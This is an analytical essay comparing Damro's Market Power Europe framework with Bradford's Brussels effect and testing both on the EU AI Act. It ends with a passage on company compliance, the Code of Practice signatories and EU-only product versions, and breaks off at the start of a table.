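# Market Power Europe and the Brussels Effect: Two Accounts of How EU Rules Spread, Tested on the AI Act

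## 2012: Damro's argument that the EU's power comes from its market

Market Power Europe and the Brussels effect are two explanations of why companies and governments outside the European Union follow EU rules. The political scientist Chad Damro (2012) proposed the first, arguing that the EU is fundamentally a large regulated market that exercises power by getting outsiders to follow its market rules. In the same year, the legal scholar Anu Bradford described the Brussels effect, in which companies spread EU rules abroad for their own commercial reasons. The EU's AI Act, adopted twelve years later, is a test of both explanations.

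In July 2007 China adopted the EU's Euro 3 emission standard, although EU regulations have no legal force there and the Chinese government can set whatever limits it likes on car exhaust. *The External Dimension of the Single Market Review* (2007), by the European Commission, includes many such cases. Foreign companies have to obey EU rules for what they sell in the EU, but this does not explain why they would obey them anywhere else, or why their governments would write them into national law.

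The explanations start from the single market, the EU's common market, in which people, goods, services and capital circulate under shared rules. The member states could remove the barriers between them only by agreeing on standards, such as what counts as a safe toy or a sound bank, so the market and its many rules developed together. According to the Commission, the EU's executive, by 2007 the market had almost half a billion consumers and was the main export destination for more than a hundred countries. Sellers from outside the EU have to meet the same standards as sellers inside it. In a policy paper that February, the European Commission (2007) described these as standards that "partners worldwide then have to meet if they are to benefit".

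The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, applies the same logic to artificial intelligence. It sorts AI systems by the risk their use carries. A few uses, such as rating citizens by their social behaviour, are illegal. High-risk systems, meaning systems in uses such as hiring or credit scoring, are legal under strict conditions: the provider has to manage risks, document the system and make human oversight possible. Chatbots and deepfakes carry duties of disclosure, and most other systems carry hardly any duties. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, which can serve many tasks, as large language models do. Their providers have to document them, respect EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data, and the providers of the most powerful models must also test for severe risks and report serious incidents. (A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the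 high-risk duties.)

The AI Act binds any company that puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It also binds foreign firms that supply or use a system whose output is used in the EU. A firm in Seoul that ranks job applicants for an employer in Lyon falls under the Act even if the software never leaves Korea. The Act does not apply to a system that the same firm sells only to Korean employers.

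### The debate over what kind of power the EU is

Damro entered a long debate among political scientists about Europe's power. In the early 1970s, François Duchêne had called Europe a civilian power, with considerable economic weight but little military force. Hedley Bull replied in 1982 that Europe was not an actor in world affairs, and recommended that it acquire stronger armed forces, including nuclear ones. Manners (2002), in *Normative Power Europe*, thought the debate focused too much on how closely the EU resembled a state. He argued that the EU was distinctive because it could shape what other countries regard as normal. He found five core norms in its treaties and declarations (peace, liberty, democracy, the rule of law and human rights) and four minor, more contested ones (social solidarity, anti-discrimination, sustainable development and good governance). These norms spread in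 several ways, from unintended example to the conditions the EU attaches to trade and aid.

Manners's test case was the death penalty. Ukraine promised to halt executions when it joined the Council of Europe, a separate human-rights organisation, in 1995, but executed 167 people in 1996. It abolished the penalty in law in December 1999, after the EU had made abolition an aim of its foreign policy. Albania removed the penalty for ordinary crimes in 2000, under EU pressure and the threat of losing support for its legal reforms. Manners did not expect the EU to change minds in China or the United States. The European cases fit more than one reading, because material interests were at work as well as ideas. Albania had support to lose, and Poland and Cyprus, two more of his examples, were negotiating to join the EU at the time.

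Damro called the EU "fundamentally a large single market", though he granted that it may also have a normative identity. Market integration is the EU's oldest activity. The common market and the common trade policy go back to the 1957 Treaty of Rome.

Damro also had a complaint about method, which he set out at length in *Market Power Europe and new EU trade policies* (Damro, 2015). Norms such as solidarity or sustainable development are vague, and a single EU measure can serve one while damaging another. A rule against illegally logged timber, for example, may protect forests but hinder trade or poverty reduction. It is therefore hard to say whether the EU acts as a normative power when it spreads that rule, but researchers can find out whether another country now applies it.

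Damro looks for "externalization," which has taken place when a government, company or other actor outside the EU adheres to a level of regulation similar to the single market's, or behaves in a way that broadly satisfies EU rules. The definition is broad enough to include a company that changes its practice while its country's law stays the same.

### Market size, institutions and interests

Damro described the EU by three characteristics, each with its own research literature: the size of its market, the institutions that regulate it, and the contest among interest groups over what those institutions do. The common summary of Market Power Europe, that a big market gets its way, covers only the first.

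Damro followed the political scientist Daniel Drezner on market size, taking two mechanisms from his 2007 book *All Politics Is Global*. First, a large market changes other countries' incentives, because the more a country sells there, the more it gains by matching the market's rules. Second, it changes their expectations, because governments that believe the market's rule will prevail have little reason to hold out for another.

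Drezner thought the outcome depended on more than market size. Summarising his book in Cato Unbound (2007), he named the United States and the EU as the two markets whose governments set the rules for others, and argued that the result depends on whether they agree. After the crises of the 1990s, they agreed on stricter financial standards and used small clubs of rich countries to push them. They disagreed on genetically modified crops. The EU kept tightening its rules, the United States dominated production, neither persuaded the other to change, and the remaining countries split between them.

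Another weakness of size as an explanation is that influence can shift while markets barely change. Bach and Newman (2007), on whom Damro relied for his second characteristic, had already shown this in *Even Giants Need a Club* (2005), using securities regulation as one of their cases. Between 1983 and 1991, American stock markets fell from almost five times the size of the main European ones to less than twice their size, yet American regulators began exporting their rules in earnest during those years. In 1980 only 11 of 67 countries with stock exchanges banned insider trading; by 1998, 83 of 97 did. From the late 1990s, the ratio between the markets settled at about two and a half, but European influence grew.

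What made the difference, in their view, was regulatory capacity: a jurisdiction's ability to formulate, monitor and enforce its market rules. It has three components. Expertise means trained staff, money and experience. Coherence means that one body has clear authority over the subject, so that agencies do not pull in different directions. Sanctioning authority means the legal power to punish, by fines, by public condemnation or by shutting a firm out of the market. Bach and Newman multiply the three:

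capacity = expertise × coherence × sanctioning authority

Because expertise, coherence and sanctions are multiplied together, a regulator with a zero on any one of them scores zero overall, and a balanced regulator can score higher than a lopsided one. Suppose each component gets a score from 0 to 1 (the numbers are invented). A regulator with 0.9 for expertise, 0.9 for coherence and 0.2 for sanctions scores about 0.16 overall, while one with 0.6 for all three scores about 0.22.

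Capacity matters because a foreign government gives way when it expects to lose more by resisting than by adjusting. The size of the market determines how much it could lose by resisting. The likelihood of that loss depends on whether the regulator can discover a breach and punish it, so the threat is not credible if the regulator is feeble, even when the market is huge. Where two markets are about equally large, Drezner expects a standoff, while Bach and Newman think the side with the stronger institutions can still win. Their example is data privacy, where Europe and the United States followed opposite strategies and Europe was far more successful at exporting its model to third countries.

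The third characteristic is interest contestation, the struggle among interest groups, including foreign ones, over what the EU regulates and whether it promotes those rules abroad. Strict rules at home put local producers at a disadvantage, so they have reason to join campaigners in demanding the same rules for everyone. Political scientists call such alliances "baptists and bootleggers", after the preachers and smugglers who both favored bans on the sale of alcohol. Other groups, such as importers who want cheap supplies or foreign manufacturers with lobbyists in Brussels, oppose these demands. Which coalition wins affects whether the EU tries to spread a rule. A framework based only on market size can't explain this effect, because the market is the same size whichever side wins.

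Damro hypothesized that externalization becomes more likely as the market grows, as regulatory capacity rises and as the coalitions in favour of externalization gain strength. He warned that the three variables interact. For instance, institutions decide which groups get a hearing, and the groups in turn press for stronger or weaker institutions. A researcher therefore cannot simply measure each variable separately and add up the results.

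Neither of Damro's articles discusses AI, so applying the framework to the AI Act requires inference. The Act is backed by the same market as EU rules on cars or chemicals, and its penalties are large on paper, with fines of up to 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover for a banned use. Coherence is weaker because the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities in 27 countries supervise most high-risk systems. If Bach and Newman are right to multiply these factors, heavy fines cannot make up for an authority that lacks the staff to find violations. Interest contestation also suggests that the Act's reach abroad depends partly on a contest between interest groups in Brussels, including American developers.

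### Attempts, successes and the tools in between

Externalization has two stages in Damro's account. First, the EU's institutions and other actors try to get outsiders to follow a rule, and then the attempt succeeds or fails. Each stage needs different evidence, because a speech or a negotiating mandate can prove that they tried but not whether they succeeded.

The EU can get from one stage to the other by means ranging from persuasion to coercion. It can promise benefits, as it does under GSP+, a trade scheme that offers enhanced preferences to countries that ratify and implement international conventions on human rights, labour, the environment and good governance. It can threaten losses, especially of access to its market, or bring a trade dispute against another government. It can also write internal rules that apply directly to foreign firms, as EU competition law does when the Commission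 blocks a merger between non-European companies because it would harm European consumers. By this classification, the AI Act is an internal rule aimed partly at foreign firms.

In the 2015 chapter, Damro applied the framework to one case, the EU's free trade agreement with South Korea. In 2007 the European Commission had named the Korean negotiations as one of the first chances to test a new kind of trade deal with a strong regulatory component. The Commission expected convergence on EU rules to be harder with countries outside Europe's neighbourhood, and it aimed for convergence on "EU or international standards" in selected areas.

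Chapter 13 of the finished agreement commits both sides to sustainable development, a goal too vague to trace. But an annex lists thirteen areas of cooperation, including trade measures against illegal logging, which the EU addresses in a precise 2010 regulation. The question therefore narrows to whether South Korea comes to follow the EU's timber rules.

All three characteristics are present in this case. The size of the EU market gives Korean exporters and their government a reason to cooperate. The chapter sets broad goals but leaves the details open, so it requires further talks between governments, which the EU's institutions shape. Interest groups have a formal role because the agreement sets up advisory groups of environmental, labour and business organisations to comment on how the chapter works in practice.

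Damro wrote that a researcher would have to establish two things to show success. First, South Korea must have changed its rules or behaviour to fit the EU's timber law, for example because exporters now document that their wood is legal. Second, it must have done so as a result of the agreement and the cooperation under it. The second condition is much harder to establish, because a country may tighten its logging rules for reasons unrelated to the EU. Damro conceded that sufficient evidence might be difficult to find, and he did not look for it, so the case only illustrates how a test would run.

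### The evidence Damro offered

Damro's 2012 article covers what the EU wants more than what it achieves. He drew on Commission strategy papers from 2001, 2006, 2007 and 2010, which are strong evidence that officials meant EU rules to spread and did not just notice it afterwards. In 2007 the European Commission wanted to expand "the regulatory space of the single market" and to make European norms "the reference for global standards". It had set out this approach a year earlier in its trade strategy, *Global Europe*. It also proposed indicators to measure how well a new EU rule might serve as a model for foreign regulators.

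To show results, Damro used examples that the Commission had chosen. The main one was GSM, the European standard for mobile telephones, which by 2007 had 860 networks in 220 countries and territories and almost 2.5 billion handsets. Others were chemicals and aviation safety. According to the European Commission's *A single market for 21st century Europe* (2007), the EU had set new rules in these fields "which are gradually being adopted across the world". Damro's quotation omits the word "gradually", which makes the claim stronger than the Commission's.

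These successes deserve some scepticism, because the Commission was assessing its own work in a paper that argued for more of it. GSM did spread, but a telephone company in Africa could choose it because the equipment was good and cheap, without considering the single market. An even odder item on the Commission's list was the international accounting standards that the EU adopted in 2005. More than a hundred jurisdictions had come to require or allow them, but a private international body writes them, so the EU was an important early adopter of someone else's rules. The same officials also admitted that the European regulatory model "cannot be exported directly".

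Damro's strongest evidence that the EU tries to influence other countries came from trade policy, where it openly attaches conditions to market access. It does not always try equally hard, and several of its textile agreements, including those with Cambodia, Laos and Nepal, contain no human rights clause. Damro suggested that resistance from trading partners may help explain such gaps, since such demands can cause negotiations to fail.

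Damro describes the 2012 article as a framework for analysis rather than a full explanatory theory, and the article leaves the measurement of success to later research. The framework may be hard to disprove. In the 2015 chapter, Damro wrote that failed attempts would not undermine the view of the EU as Market Power Europe, because the three characteristics ought to explain when the EU tries and when it holds back. That is reasonable if researchers measure the characteristics beforehand. If they measure them afterwards, they can attribute any success to the power of the market and any failure to low capacity or the wrong coalition winning, so the framework fits every outcome.

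Damro also allowed that externalization may be unintentional, which fits poorly with a sequence that begins with an attempt. A manufacturer in Seoul may adopt an EU standard for all its customers even though nobody in Brussels is trying to make it do so. The European Commission described such behaviour in 2007, writing that many global companies that produce for the EU market also apply its standards elsewhere because they can assume that their products will then find easier acceptance. Bach and Newman had expressly excluded this sort of harmonization, in which no one promotes the rule and there is no conflict of interest, from their theory. Damro included it, but his tools are for deliberate promotion and do not explain why a company would go further than the law requires, as the companies at the centre of Bradford's Brussels effect do.

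## 2012 to 2020: Bradford's Brussels effect and how it differs from Damro's account

Companies that sell in California have to meet its strict consumer and environmental rules, and many of them save money by making everything they sell in the United States to the same standard. In the 1990s the political scientist David Vogel called this pattern the California effect. Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, applied the idea worldwide, with the EU in California's place. She argued that EU rules spread to other countries without needing international institutions or the cooperation of other governments.

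In *Exporting Standards*, a shorter version of the article, Bradford (2014) wrote that the EU "does not have to do anything except regulate its own market". Her book followed in 2020. Reviewing it in *Anu Bradford, The Brussels Effect*, Patrin (2021) found that the book added little to the basic theory but supported it with new evidence.

### Five conditions

Earlier writers had explained the California effect mainly by market size and economies of scale. Bradford named five conditions that must all hold before a rule spreads this way.

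The first is a large market. The EU's power over a company depends on how much the company relies on that market, so it varies between industries and even between competitors. One EU directive regulates the recyclable parts and toxic metals in cars. According to Bradford, it made little difference to American car makers, who sold almost no cars to the EU, while Korean and Japanese makers, who sold many there, adapted.

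The second condition is regulatory capacity, which Bradford, like Damro, took partly from Bach and Newman. The EU lacks this capacity where member states have kept the power to regulate, as in corporate taxation.

Third, the rules must be stricter than those elsewhere. A company that meets the strictest standard usually meets all the others too, so it can use that one standard everywhere. Until the 1980s, the United States often had the strictest consumer and environmental rules, and European firms adjusted to them. Since then, the EU has often had the strictest rules, and American firms have adjusted to them.

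Bradford concluded from this that the stricter regulator wins even when two great powers disagree, provided that the other conditions hold. This contradicts Drezner, who expected such disagreements, like the one over genetically modified crops, to produce rival standards. She pointed out that some American farmers grow only the modified crops that the EU has approved, because keeping unapproved crops apart requires separate fields, equipment and storage. Both can be right about the crops, since Drezner looked at the standards governments set and Bradford at those producers follow.

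However, companies do not always adopt the strictest rule. In an interview in *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) observed that technology companies do not adopt China's more stringent rules on online speech because they would rather consumers associate them with the values behind EU rules. That explanation is close to Manners's, since it depends on the appeal of the EU's values. Another possible reason is that China's market is not fully open to foreign companies, so they have less to gain by adapting to it.

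The fourth condition is that the targets of the rule cannot move away. Consumers stay where they are, so a company that wants to sell to Europeans has to follow European rules. Capital is more mobile, so if the EU taxed financial transactions, traders could take their business to other financial centres.

The last condition is non-divisibility, which holds when making a separate version for the EU costs a company more than using one version everywhere. The reason is often economic. Bradford reports that Dow Chemical made all its production comply with REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, wherever it sold the products, and that Estée Lauder used a single safety standard for 95 per cent of its production. The reason can also be technical, as when Google had difficulty isolating the data it collected in Europe. By contrast, film distributors can easily divide their market with DVD region codes,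 and an employer can follow European labour law in Europe and looser laws elsewhere.

### Obeying EU law is not yet the Brussels effect

With a large market, capable regulators, strict rules and consumers who can't move elsewhere, the EU can make foreign companies obey its rules, but only in its own market. A toy maker that sells one version in the EU and a cheaper, less safe one everywhere else complies with EU law, but the rule has not spread. Bradford says the effect begins only when the company decides to apply the standard worldwide. The firm in Seoul that ranks job applicants for an employer in Lyon would be an example of the effect if it also followed the AI Act's rules when serving Korean employers.

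Some of Bradford's examples do not fit this distinction well. In 2001 the EU prohibited General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, although the American authorities had cleared it. Two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another, so the prohibition ended the deal everywhere. Bradford calls this legal non-divisibility, but neither company chose to extend a European standard. Damro had used such mergers to illustrate how the EU applies its rules directly to foreign firms, and that description seems to fit better.

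The same goes for her example of the EU's emissions trading scheme. On a flight from San Francisco to London, only 9 per cent of the emissions occur in EU airspace, but the scheme as she describes it required the airline to buy permits for all of them. The law itself covers emissions outside EU airspace, and the airline does only what the law requires.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a clearer case. It binds a foreign company that offers services to people in the EU, but it does not require the company to treat customers in Brazil or the United States the same way. According to Columbia Business School, many large non-EU companies nevertheless follow it in all their operations. Bradford gives a technical reason. The GDPR requires companies to build privacy into the design of their products, and once they have, keeping one design is often easier than keeping two.

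### The company's choice in numbers

The choice comes down to a comparison of costs. Suppose a manufacturer already meets an EU rule for its European customers. Let D be the yearly cost of keeping a separate EU version, for example by running a second production line. Let L be the profit it would lose each year by applying the EU rule elsewhere, because its products would cost more to make or sell less well. (The letters and all the figures here are invented.)

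If D is 5 million euros and L is 2 million, the company saves 3 million a year by following the EU rule everywhere, which is the Brussels effect. If L is 12 million instead, the company saves 7 million by making a separate version for the EU and following the rule only there.

The company also has to earn enough in the EU to make either option worthwhile. Let P be its yearly profit on EU sales, after the cost of meeting the rule there but before D or L. It stays in the EU if

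P > min(D, L)

which means that its EU profit exceeds the cost of the cheaper option. Suppose P is 4 million. The company with an L of 2 million stays and applies the rule worldwide. The company with an L of 12 million leaves, because even the cheaper option, a separate version, would cost it 5 million.

Under the strictness condition, a rule has to be strict to override other countries' rules, but stricter rules tend to raise L because they cost more to apply to customers who never asked for them. Companies may therefore apply a very strict rule only in Europe. Reputation can lower L, however, if customers elsewhere also value the higher standard.

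The effect can also fade even if the law stays the same. Bradford expected new technology to make it cheaper to produce different versions for different markets, and thought the Brussels effect itself would encourage companies to develop it. If D fell from 5 million to 1 million in the first example, the company would make separate versions of its product.

Bradford says non-divisibility is the most analytically important condition in the theory. It is also the easiest to misuse. In the 2021 interview, she said a company's wish to keep a uniform global brand can make a product non-divisible, even where the company could divide its production. If researchers infer non-divisibility from a company's decision not to divide its product, the condition cannot explain that decision. To avoid this, they would have to estimate D and L before the company makes its choice.

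### From companies to governments

Bradford's de facto effect occurs when companies apply EU rules to products they sell outside the EU, even if other countries' laws do not change. The de jure effect occurs when governments outside the EU adopt laws modelled on EU law.

In Bradford's account, competition at home connects the two. Suppose an American exporter has converted all its production to an EU standard, while its American competitors that do not export still follow the cheaper American one. The exporter has a reason to lobby for an American law that copies the EU's, because the law would raise its competitors' costs but not its own. Those competitors were happy for the exporter to bear European costs, but they will fight the law. The outcome depends partly on which group has more influence.

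Bradford considered it typical for foreign companies to follow EU rules without their governments copying those rules into law. She named competition, privacy and food safety as fields in which the United States kept its own laws while much of global business followed the EU's. The absence of a copied law is therefore not evidence against the de facto effect.

A copied law also does not prove that exporters lobbied for it. Bradford later described other ways that EU rules spread. EU laws are detailed and exist in many languages, so a government with few specialists can use them as a template. The EU also has political influence and bargaining power, and it offers technical assistance to countries that want to adopt its rules. Its influence, bargaining power and assistance come partly from what it does abroad, so this part of her account is close to Damro's.

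### Damro's revision of 2015

Damro's journal article *Market Power Europe* (2015), published after Bradford's first article, explained what he meant by calling his account a conceptual framework. A framework identifies factors that may matter and organises research on them. Narrower theories, of which Bradford's could be one, then have to show how a particular factor causes rules to spread.

Despite the name Market Power Europe, Damro insisted that market size was no more important than the other two characteristics in his account. He found that recent studies tended to suggest that market size may be necessary for the EU's power but is not usually sufficient. Bradford had reached the same conclusion.

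Damro now cited Bradford's 2012 article when discussing unintentional externalization. He called unintentional externalization an essential component of his account, but added that cases in which the EU makes no attempt to externalize its rules "may be rare" and hard to identify. If Bradford is right, they are common, because every company's decision to follow one standard to save money could be such a case.

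The difference may arise because Damro compared unintentional externalization to governments drawing lessons from one another or imitating one another's policies, which involves some communication. A company that simplifies its production needs no contact with the EU beyond reading the law. Externalization that the EU does not attempt may well be rare among governments and common among companies.

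Damro also responded to an objection from the political scientist Alasdair Young, who had written about the limits of EU influence on international food safety standards. As Damro reports it, Young observed that much of the literature on the EU as a global regulator treats it as a dominant player. Damro replied that he does not assume this in his framework. He wrote that "failure is a very real possibility" when the EU tries to spread a rule, and that only empirical research can establish how much influence it has.

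This reply is a fair defense of Damro's own account, though it means his framework doesn't estimate how often the EU succeeds. Young's objection is stronger against Bradford, who wrote that the stricter regulator prevails whenever her conditions hold and called the EU a global hegemon. Still, her conditions also identify cases where the EU should have little influence, such as American cars, DVDs and wages.

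### How far the two accounts are rivals

| | Market Power Europe | Brussels effect |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of claim | A framework that organises possible causes | A theory that names the conditions under which rules spread |
| Who acts | EU institutions, member states and interest groups | Mainly companies that sell both in the EU and elsewhere |
| Intention | Usually deliberate; spread without an EU attempt is possible but may be rare | Unnecessary; spread is mostly a by-product of regulating the EU's own market |
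| Coercion | One of the EU's tools, along with persuasion | Unnecessary; the prospect of losing the EU market is enough |
| Role of interest groups | They influence whether the EU promotes a rule abroad | They support strict rules in the EU; foreign exporters later lobby at home |
| What counts as failure | The EU tries to spread a rule and outsiders do not follow it | The five conditions hold, but companies apply the rule only in the EU |

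Damro is more a rival to Manners than to Bradford. He developed his account as an alternative to Manners's Normative Power Europe, and Bradford also challenged the view that the EU is above all a normative power that leads by example. Patrin contrasts Bradford's theory with a literature centred on the EU's active efforts to shape rules abroad. She includes Manners in that literature but does not mention Damro.

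Bradford cites Damro's 2012 article several times in *Exporting Standards*, always together with other works, but she does not set out his argument. In one place, she lists it among studies that treat market size as the best proxy for a country's influence. That description covers only one of Damro's three characteristics. Later she cites it to support her own point about regulatory capacity. She also refers to Damro and others for accounts of how the EU uses diplomacy, trade conditions and sanctions, which she says can operate alongside the Brussels effect.

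The two accounts also complement each other on interest groups. Bradford's theory requires the EU to prefer strict rules, and lobbying can change that preference. Since EU rules affect products around the world, foreign companies have good reason to lobby in Brussels. In the 2020 book, Bradford argued that they rarely succeed. Patrin, who had worked in Brussels as a consultant, thought this view too lenient and pointed out that trade associations had helped to weaken EU limits on carbon dioxide emissions. She asked whether the Brussels effect might attract so much lobbying that it weakens the strict rules on which it depends. Damro's interest contestation covers the same struggle, so it could help explain when the EU prefers strict rules.

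Damro and Bradford disagree about how much the EU's own efforts matter. Damro starts by asking whether the EU tries to spread a rule. For Bradford, the external effect is largely an "inadvertent by-product" of building the single market, and would occur even if nobody in Brussels wanted it. She later conceded that the EU had become more aware of the effect and that it gave the Commission a useful foreign policy tool. A review of her book from the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, went further and argued that this awareness had encouraged the EU's regulators. The Commission papers that Damro collected already show such awareness.

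Bradford also predicted that the EU would negotiate common standards mainly where market forces do not spread its rules, for instance in countries that buy a lot from European companies but sell little to Europe. Producers there have no reason to follow EU rules, and the EU's exporters want local competitors to face the same rules.

If that is correct, comparing effort with results would be misleading, because the EU would try hardest in the most difficult cases and its efforts would look useless even if they helped. A better test would follow one rule over time as the EU's promotion of it changes, while the rule and the market stay roughly the same. If companies kept applying the rule worldwide after the EU stopped promoting it, that would support Bradford's view that the market is enough. If they went back to separate versions, or if governments lost interest in copying the rule, the EU's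 efforts would seem to matter as much as Damro's approach suggests.

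## Since 2021: whether companies apply the AI Act outside the EU

The AI Act's timetable allows a rough version of such a test, because for a year the rule and the market were both in place without the threat of punishment. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine them until August 2026 (Soares, 2026).

Bradford's theory implies that companies will apply the Act worldwide when an AI product is hard to split into EU and non-EU versions, and only in the EU when it is easy to split. It also implies that EU diplomacy will make no difference.

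One can infer from Damro's framework that companies comply in response to pressure. If so, compliance should rise when the Commission gains the power to punish them, and be highest among the firms with the most to lose in Europe.

Both accounts predict that companies will obey the Act more carefully inside the EU once they can be fined, since Bradford's theory also requires a capable regulator. Companies' behaviour outside the EU is therefore more useful for comparing the two. If a developer follows the Act for its Brazilian customers because one version is cheaper than two, that fits Bradford's theory. If it changes its practice in California only after a letter from EU regulators, Damro's framework explains the change better.

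### Two forecasts from 2022

While the Act was still a draft, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) tentatively forecast in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* that companies would apply parts of it outside the EU. They expected this above all from large American technology companies with high-risk systems. Estimates put such systems at 5 to 15 per cent of the EU's AI market.

They adapted Bradford's conditions to AI. Like her, they asked whether the targets of a rule can move away, but they also asked how strongly demand reacts to the rule. If customers readily abandon a product when compliance makes it more expensive or less capable, the company has more reason to leave the EU or to sell a non-compliant version elsewhere.

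They also explained why it is costly to make two versions of some AI products. A developer may have to change a fundamental feature early in development, which they called "early forking", and then maintain two sets of technology in parallel. If a rule concerns training data, for example, the versions have to separate before training starts.

On this basis, Siegmann and Anderljung thought the effect particularly likely for medical devices, some systems for managing workers, certain legal technology and some systems that sort people by biometric data. They thought it less likely for credit scoring and many government uses, because those markets are more regional. Among the duties, they picked out risk management, record-keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

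Siegmann and Anderljung saw a modest chance that companies would label AI-generated content everywhere, since removing the labels outside Europe might look dishonest. The draft AI Act had no special rules for general-purpose models, then often called foundation models. Siegmann and Anderljung thought developers might make these models comply with EU rules anyway, so that products built on them would be legal in Europe by default.

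The Commission estimated that the draft would add 6 to 10 per cent to the cost of developing a high-risk system, and a study it had commissioned put the figure as high as 17 per cent. Siegmann and Anderljung pointed out that companies pay much of this only once. That makes worldwide compliance more likely, because a company that has developed a European version can sell it elsewhere without paying those one-off costs again. Only the running costs and any loss of performance would discourage it from doing so.

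Alex Engler, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, was more doubtful. In *The EU AI Act will have global impact* (2022), he argued that the effect would vary widely between sectors and that Europe alone would not set a comprehensive international standard. In a shorter version, he expected the Act to add to the EU's influence over some online platforms but otherwise to shape international regulation only moderately.

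Siegmann and Anderljung had also predicted a partial effect, so the two forecasts differ less than they seem to. Soon after the EU adopted the Act, *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* gave further reasons to doubt a Brussels effect, based on the emerging AI market and the law's form and contents.

### How hard three AI products are to split

If the firm in Seoul that ranks job applicants for an employer in Lyon retrains its model to meet the Act's accuracy requirements, its Korean customers will probably get the new model too. Otherwise the firm would have to maintain both models.

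Human oversight is different because it depends on what recruiters do with the ranking. The firm can give the employer in Lyon tools and training for questioning the results, while letting Korean employers reject applicants automatically. The engineering might therefore spread without the protection the Act is meant to give applicants.

AI inside a medical device, such as a surgical robot, looks harder to split into EU and non-EU versions. The draft Act made its requirements part of the third-party assessment that such devices already needed in the EU. A second version of the software for the same machine would need its own design work, tests and documentation. With a single version, the manufacturer may still have to file separately with each country's regulator, but every filing can cover the same device.

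Neither product is evidence for or against the forecast yet, because the EU has postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027 and, for AI in regulated products, until August 2028.

A company can easily sell a general-purpose model differently in each market, but it can't easily develop a separate model for each one. Because the training is shared, duties that affect the training data or the model as a whole are hard to confine to Europe. If a developer leaves out certain works to comply with EU copyright law, the model lacks those works everywhere. Tests for severe risks also cover the one model that all customers use, and anyone in Brazil can read the summary of training data published to meet EU requirements.

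A company that runs its model on its own servers can vary access by region. It can switch off a feature for European users or show a label only to them. It can also release the model in Europe a few months late and lose only those months of European revenue. Delay therefore gives the company an option besides obeying the Act immediately or leaving the market.

### The companies that cite the Act

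The most widely quoted evidence of a Brussels effect comes from *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), a study by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO of what companies around the world disclose about their use of AI. Hajdari's Euronews article *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* reported that 47 per cent of the companies citing the Act have their headquarters outside the EU, though this is a share of a small number of companies.

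The study covers 2,972 companies (2,973 in Hajdari's article). Of these, 13 per cent say that they align their AI strategy with a formal governance framework. Of that 13 per cent, 53 per cent cite the AI Act, and 47 per cent of those are based outside the EU:

2,972 × 0.13 × 0.53 × 0.47 ≈ 96

About 96 companies, or 3 per cent of the sample, are therefore non-EU firms that cite the Act. The published percentages are rounded, so the true number could be from 91 to 102.

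According to Hajdari, 35 per cent of these companies (about 34) are American, and nearly 40 per cent are information technology firms. British, Swiss and Norwegian firms are also prominent. Hajdari described the effect as "concentrated where market incentives to align are strongest". Both accounts would predict this, since companies with many European customers have the most to gain from a single standard and the most to lose from a penalty.

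A company can cite the AI Act without complying with it. Only 12.4 per cent of all companies in the sample report a policy for human oversight of their AI systems. Hajdari reported that even among the companies most engaged with the Act, fewer than one in four check whether their AI could harm employees' rights. Non-EU firms that cite the Act are more likely than EU companies to have an AI plan and board oversight, but these are easier to announce than to carry out.

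Hajdari's article also began by wrongly stating that nearly half of the companies citing the Act "have no legal obligation to follow it". The article later explained that the Act also binds foreign firms that do business in the EU, so many of the 96 may be citing a law that already binds their European business or soon will.

Other companies may follow the Act because a customer requires it. Okoro and Radeljić (2026), in *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe*, distinguished between companies that the Act binds directly and companies that meet its requirements through contracts. A lender in the EU can ask a credit-scoring firm in Lagos for test results, audit rights and evidence of human oversight before signing a contract, even where it is unclear whether the Act binds the firm.

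Such contracts can change how a Nigerian company works without an EU official ever visiting it. But they cover only the company's work for its European client. A researcher looking for the Brussels effect would need to know whether the company offers the same safeguards to clients outside the EU, such as a bank in Nairobi, and cannot learn that by counting citations.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

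For general-purpose models, companies have made more specific commitments. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter concerns only the most advanced models. Developers can follow the Code to show that they comply with the Act.

Euronews (2025) counted 26 companies among the first to sign the code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. An earlier version of the European Commission's list of signatories had 28 names. By September 2026, the list in the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had 21, including Anthropic. None of the names missing from the later list belonged to a large model developer.

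Meta refused to sign the Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the Act (Euronews, 2025). TechInformed reported that Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticised the rest as "overreach", and that no Chinese company was on the list of signatories. Meta and xAI must still find other ways to meet the legal duties behind the chapters they rejected.

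*AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. This gave companies a reason to sign that has little to do with the cost of separate versions. The article also reported that the American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. This looks more like Damro's mixture of inducement and threat than Bradford's market forces, although the threat was still a year away and Meta was prepared to risk it.

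Signing the Code does not show that a company applies it worldwide. The Commission presents the Code as a way to demonstrate compliance with EU law, and that purpose does not require companies to follow it for customers elsewhere. In practice, the safety chapter probably affects those customers too, because a developer that offers the same model everywhere tests it and protects it from theft for all users at once. Even then, the EU may not be the reason for these practices, since several American developers had already made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration.

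Labels for AI-generated content may be a clearer test. The EU's labelling duties began to apply in August 2026, and more than 180 organisations, including OpenAI, signed a separate code on labelling. OpenAI uses content credentials, which record where a file came from, and invisible watermarks. If companies keep such marks on content for users in non-EU countries that don't require them, Siegmann and Anderljung's modest forecast will have come true.

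### EU-only versions and delayed releases

Technology companies have often treated Europeans differently from users elsewhere, but mostly because of laws other than the AI Act. The Centre for European Reform's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* (2025) describes several cases, some involving the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms.

| Company and product | What happened in Europe | EU law behind it |
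|---|---|---|
| Meta: Facebook and Instagram | A version with paid subscriptions in place of targeted advertising | Data protection (GDPR) |
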